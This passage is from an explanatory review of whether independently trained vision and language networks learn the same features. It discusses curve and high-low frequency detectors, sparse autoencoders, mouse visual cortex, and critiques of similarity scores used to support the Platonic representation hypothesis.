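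Olah and colleagues show both kinds of detector in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that the high-low detectors sit 29 to 33 per cent of the way through each of four networks, though AlexNet has so few layers that its figure can only roughly match the others. A version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places also has some candidate detectors.

Olah and colleagues call their evidence anecdotal, since they had not compared networks systematically. They also point out that two units can be highly correlated and still detect different things, as a fur detector and a dog-body detector might. Collecting examples also favors shared features, because someone who looks for a known feature in a new network will notice when it turns up, but a feature that only one network has is unlikely to get into the collection.

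### Features that no single unit represents

Some members of the curve family were missing from InceptionV1, in that no unit responded to curves at certain orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for them with sparse autoencoders, which apply the idea of sparse coding to a layer's activity instead of to pixels. If x is the list of the layer's responses at one position in the image, the autoencoder approximates it as

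x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction in the space of responses, and only a few of the amounts fᵢ(x) are far from zero at once. In the curve-detecting layer, Gorton allowed eight times as many directions as there were units. Some of the directions matched the known curve detectors, and others filled several of the gaps.

The method also split the activity of a unit that responds to curves at two very different orientations. This produced two ordinary curve detectors and a third detector that still responded to both orientations. When Gorton increased the penalty on active features, the third detector's peak response shrank and those of the other two grew, which suggests that the third was an artefact of a weak penalty.

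Gorton describes the work as a very early report and gives examples but no systematic test. Because orientation is continuous, an autoencoder with so many spare directions may place a curve detector at almost any angle, whether or not the network treats that angle separately. Checking whether later layers use the new directions individually would help settle this. The result does show that comparing networks unit by unit can miss features they share, but Gorton studied only one network, so it doesn't show that the missing detectors recur.

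### A prediction about animals

Olah and colleagues wrote that finding a feature in a brain after it was first discovered in an artificial network would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) found something similar in mice. They recorded the responses of thousands of V1 cells to 5,100 photographs and trained a convolutional network to predict those responses. They then used the network to design 20 images for each cell that differed from one another as much as possible but should all drive the cell strongly. For a simulated simple cell, this method produced 20 nearly identical Gabor patches. For many real cells, one part of the image stayed the same while the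 other could contain any piece of a particular texture.

The next day, Ding and colleagues showed the same cells images built to this two-part description, with one fixed part and one variable part. These images drove the cells 86 per cent as strongly as the original designs did, compared with 31 per cent for images in which the texture filled the whole receptive field. In a sample of 1,200 cells, 77 per cent preferred finer detail in the variable part than in the fixed part, and 5 per cent preferred the opposite. According to the model, nearly all of these cells would respond more to a boundary between two gratings than to a single grating, but Ding and colleagues did not test this in living cells.

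This partly supports the prediction. The mouse cells compare fine detail with coarse, and they did not learn to do so from photographs with blurred backgrounds. But the coarse side has to show a specific pattern. When Ding and colleagues let both parts vary, the resulting images drove the cells less well. The units that feed InceptionV1's detectors, by contrast, mostly ignore orientation on both sides. The two systems may detect where an object ends in different ways.

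### How much of the first-layer explanation carries over?

Every first layer that learns from photographs receives much the same input. A second layer receives the output of the first, and the first layers that Li and colleagues compared spanned roughly the same space. The second layers therefore have similar statistics to learn from, so the explanation for the first layer could also apply to the second. Some evidence supports this. Brito and Gerstner gave a single neuron input from orientation-selective model cells, and it learned what amounts to a detector for longer contours. Contours in photographs also bend, so edge detectors at gradually changing angles are often active together along an arc. We would expect a layer to learn a curve detector from this pattern.

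The same reasoning gets weaker with each layer, because any difference between two networks changes the input to everything above it. Yosinski and colleagues could copy two layers, but not three, from one network to another with almost no loss. Some small depthwise filters recur at every depth, but what a deep unit detects also depends on the weights that mix the channels.

Labels should also matter more in later layers. In Chowers and Weiss's experiments, labels hardly affected the first layer's energy profile, probably because a small patch gives so little information about the class. A deep unit takes in much more of the photograph, often enough to identify the class. This may be why InceptionV1, which was trained to tell apart the more than one hundred dog breeds in ImageNet, has so many units for parts of dogs.

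Deep features often share units. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. In another part of the network, a unit detects cars quite cleanly, but the next layer spreads the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves units, since a network can usually keep two features apart if they seldom occur together. Many pairings of features would save units equally well, so there is little reason to expect two networks to learn the same ones.

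| First-layer explanation | Beyond the first layer | Result that would support carrying it over |
|---|---|---|
| Networks receive the same input | True only as far as their earlier layers agree | Sparse coding learns curve detectors from the first-layer outputs of several networks |
| Labels hardly matter | Less true as units take in more of the image | Networks trained on random labels still learn curve detectors |
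| Contours cause the filters | Plausible for curves | Networks trained only on straight-edged shapes learn Gabor-like filters but no curve detectors |
| Each filter can be studied alone | Often false | Sparse autoencoders find the same features in independently trained networks |

High-low frequency detectors allow a similar test. If they come from camera blur, they should become rarer in a network trained on pictures that are sharp throughout. If they don't, differences in texture between objects and their backgrounds would be a better explanation.

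### Agreement between networks at different depths

If the first layer is special, agreement between networks should fall with depth. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared pairs of ResNets and VGGs that differed only in their random starting weights. Agreement was highest in the earliest layers and fell steadily, though it stayed above 0.5 in the deep layers. When they tested the networks on 17 sets of altered or unusual images, agreement stayed about the same in the early layers but dropped in the deeper ones.

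However, high agreement in the earliest layers doesn't require learning. Kapoor and colleagues found that training barely changed it there and sometimes lowered it, because even random filters compute nearly linear functions of the same pixels. Training raised average agreement by 145 per cent across the first half of the network and by 494 per cent across the second half. By this measure, learning adds most to agreement in deep layers, where untrained networks agree least, so these scores give little support to the idea that learned convergence peaks at Gabor filters.

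Nearly all the final agreement appeared within the first pass through the training images, long before accuracy levelled off. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that shared image statistics and network design matter more than the solution to the task. That is plausible and would extend part of the first-layer explanation to the whole network. But one pass through ImageNet covers more than a million labelled photographs, so the labels could already have had an effect by then.

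In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 models of many designs. For each model, they measured how similar its responses were for every pair of 22,248 object photographs, and broke the resulting table into 50 dimensions, each of which groups certain photographs together. They then scored each dimension by how well it matched its counterparts in the other models, from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match.

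| Depth in the network | Average match with other models | Correlation between a dimension's match and its semantic content |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.377 | 0.26 |
| Half | 0.349 | 0.31 |
| Nine tenths | 0.243 | 0.48 |
| Second-to-last layer | 0.196 | 0.61 |

Mahner and colleagues caution that they scored each depth only against the same depth in other models, so the averages are not strictly comparable across depths. The last column shows that the dimensions that recur near the output tend to group photographs by what they show, such as animals or food. Human raters could not make sense of most of those specific to one model. So late layers are less similar across models, but the similarity that remains isn't just left over from the way early layers detect edges.

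The same study supports the point about labels. It included 25 networks with the same design and training photographs but different tasks. The networks trained on semantic tasks had the most widely shared dimensions, and the one trained to remove noise had the least widely shared. The comparison is somewhat biased against the denoiser, since at least 64 of the study's 162 models were ImageNet classifiers.

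Agreement between networks doesn't always fall with depth. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) finds a decline followed by a slight rise near the output. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) cites a comparison in which convolutional networks and vision transformers differed in early layers and converged in later ones. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a more extreme case in language models, whose similarity rises from 0.000 in the first layer to 0.944 in the middle. Their first layers differ because each model divides text into its own vocabulary of pieces. First layers evidently have no special tendency to converge unless the networks receive their input in the same form.

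### Are networks converging on reality?

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis predicts much more convergence than Gabor filters alone would suggest. It starts from the observation that distant parts of the world usually affect each other through a small amount of information. For example, a gas has an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature and pressure summarize it well enough for most purposes. The hypothesis is that many different learners will find the same summaries. Contours fit this idea well, since the angle of a contour at one point helps predict the pixels further along it. Mahner and colleagues' semantic dimensions are better evidence, because they are closer to the objects the hypothesis is about. The more widely shared a model's dimensions were, the better it predicted human judgements of similarity (a correlation of 0.76) and the activity of cells in a high-level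 visual area of macaques (0.74).

The Platonic representation hypothesis, from Huh and colleagues in 2024, holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when they are trained on different kinds of data. One proposed reason is that hard tasks have fewer good solutions, an idea that *Contravariance Theory* (2026) develops. Gabor-like filters are poor evidence for this hypothesis because even ICA, which has only a single layer of filters, learns them.

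In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that model size alone inflates some of the scores used to support the hypothesis. One common score, CKA, compares two models' overall patterns of similarity between inputs. For two unrelated sets of random features, each with d units and measured on n inputs, their analysis implies a score of roughly d/(n + d), which is 0.5 when there are as many units as inputs and 0.89 when there are eight times as many. The effect is smaller in real networks because their units are correlated. Searching for the best-matching pair of layers inflates the score further, since deeper models offer more pairs to choose from.

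To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions to measure the scores expected by chance. The correction lowered the correlation between the vision-language CKA score and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a score based on each item's ten nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which items are alike but not on the overall arrangement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes part of this, reporting that relations between distant items converge too, and that agreement weakens mainly when the test requires matching distances.

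None of these scores identifies individual features, so they can't confirm that networks share curve detectors, let alone circuits. *Dogs aren't Cars* adds that CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual images, so two models can score well just because both separate dogs from cars. Kapoor and colleagues used a stricter test that matched single units. Randomly rotating a layer's axes made the match worse in convolutional networks, which shows that their units are partly shared, but made no difference in vision transformers. A catalogue of universal features for transformers would therefore have to list directions found by some other method, and its contents would depend on that method.

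Critics also question what convergence would mean. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that untrained language models resembled one another more than trained ones did (0.864 against 0.612), and attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared design and data. Vision models also share data in the sense that people took the photographs, usually of things that matter to people and are a convenient size to photograph. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge this limit. When they compared four networks of one design, the one trained only on faces had an average match of 0.056, about half the 0.106 of the one trained on ImageNet. This objection applies much less to Gabor-like filters, since ICA also learns them from simulated retinal waves, which don't depend on what people choose to photograph. The evidence for curve detectors and dog-head detectors still comes from networks trained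 on photographs.
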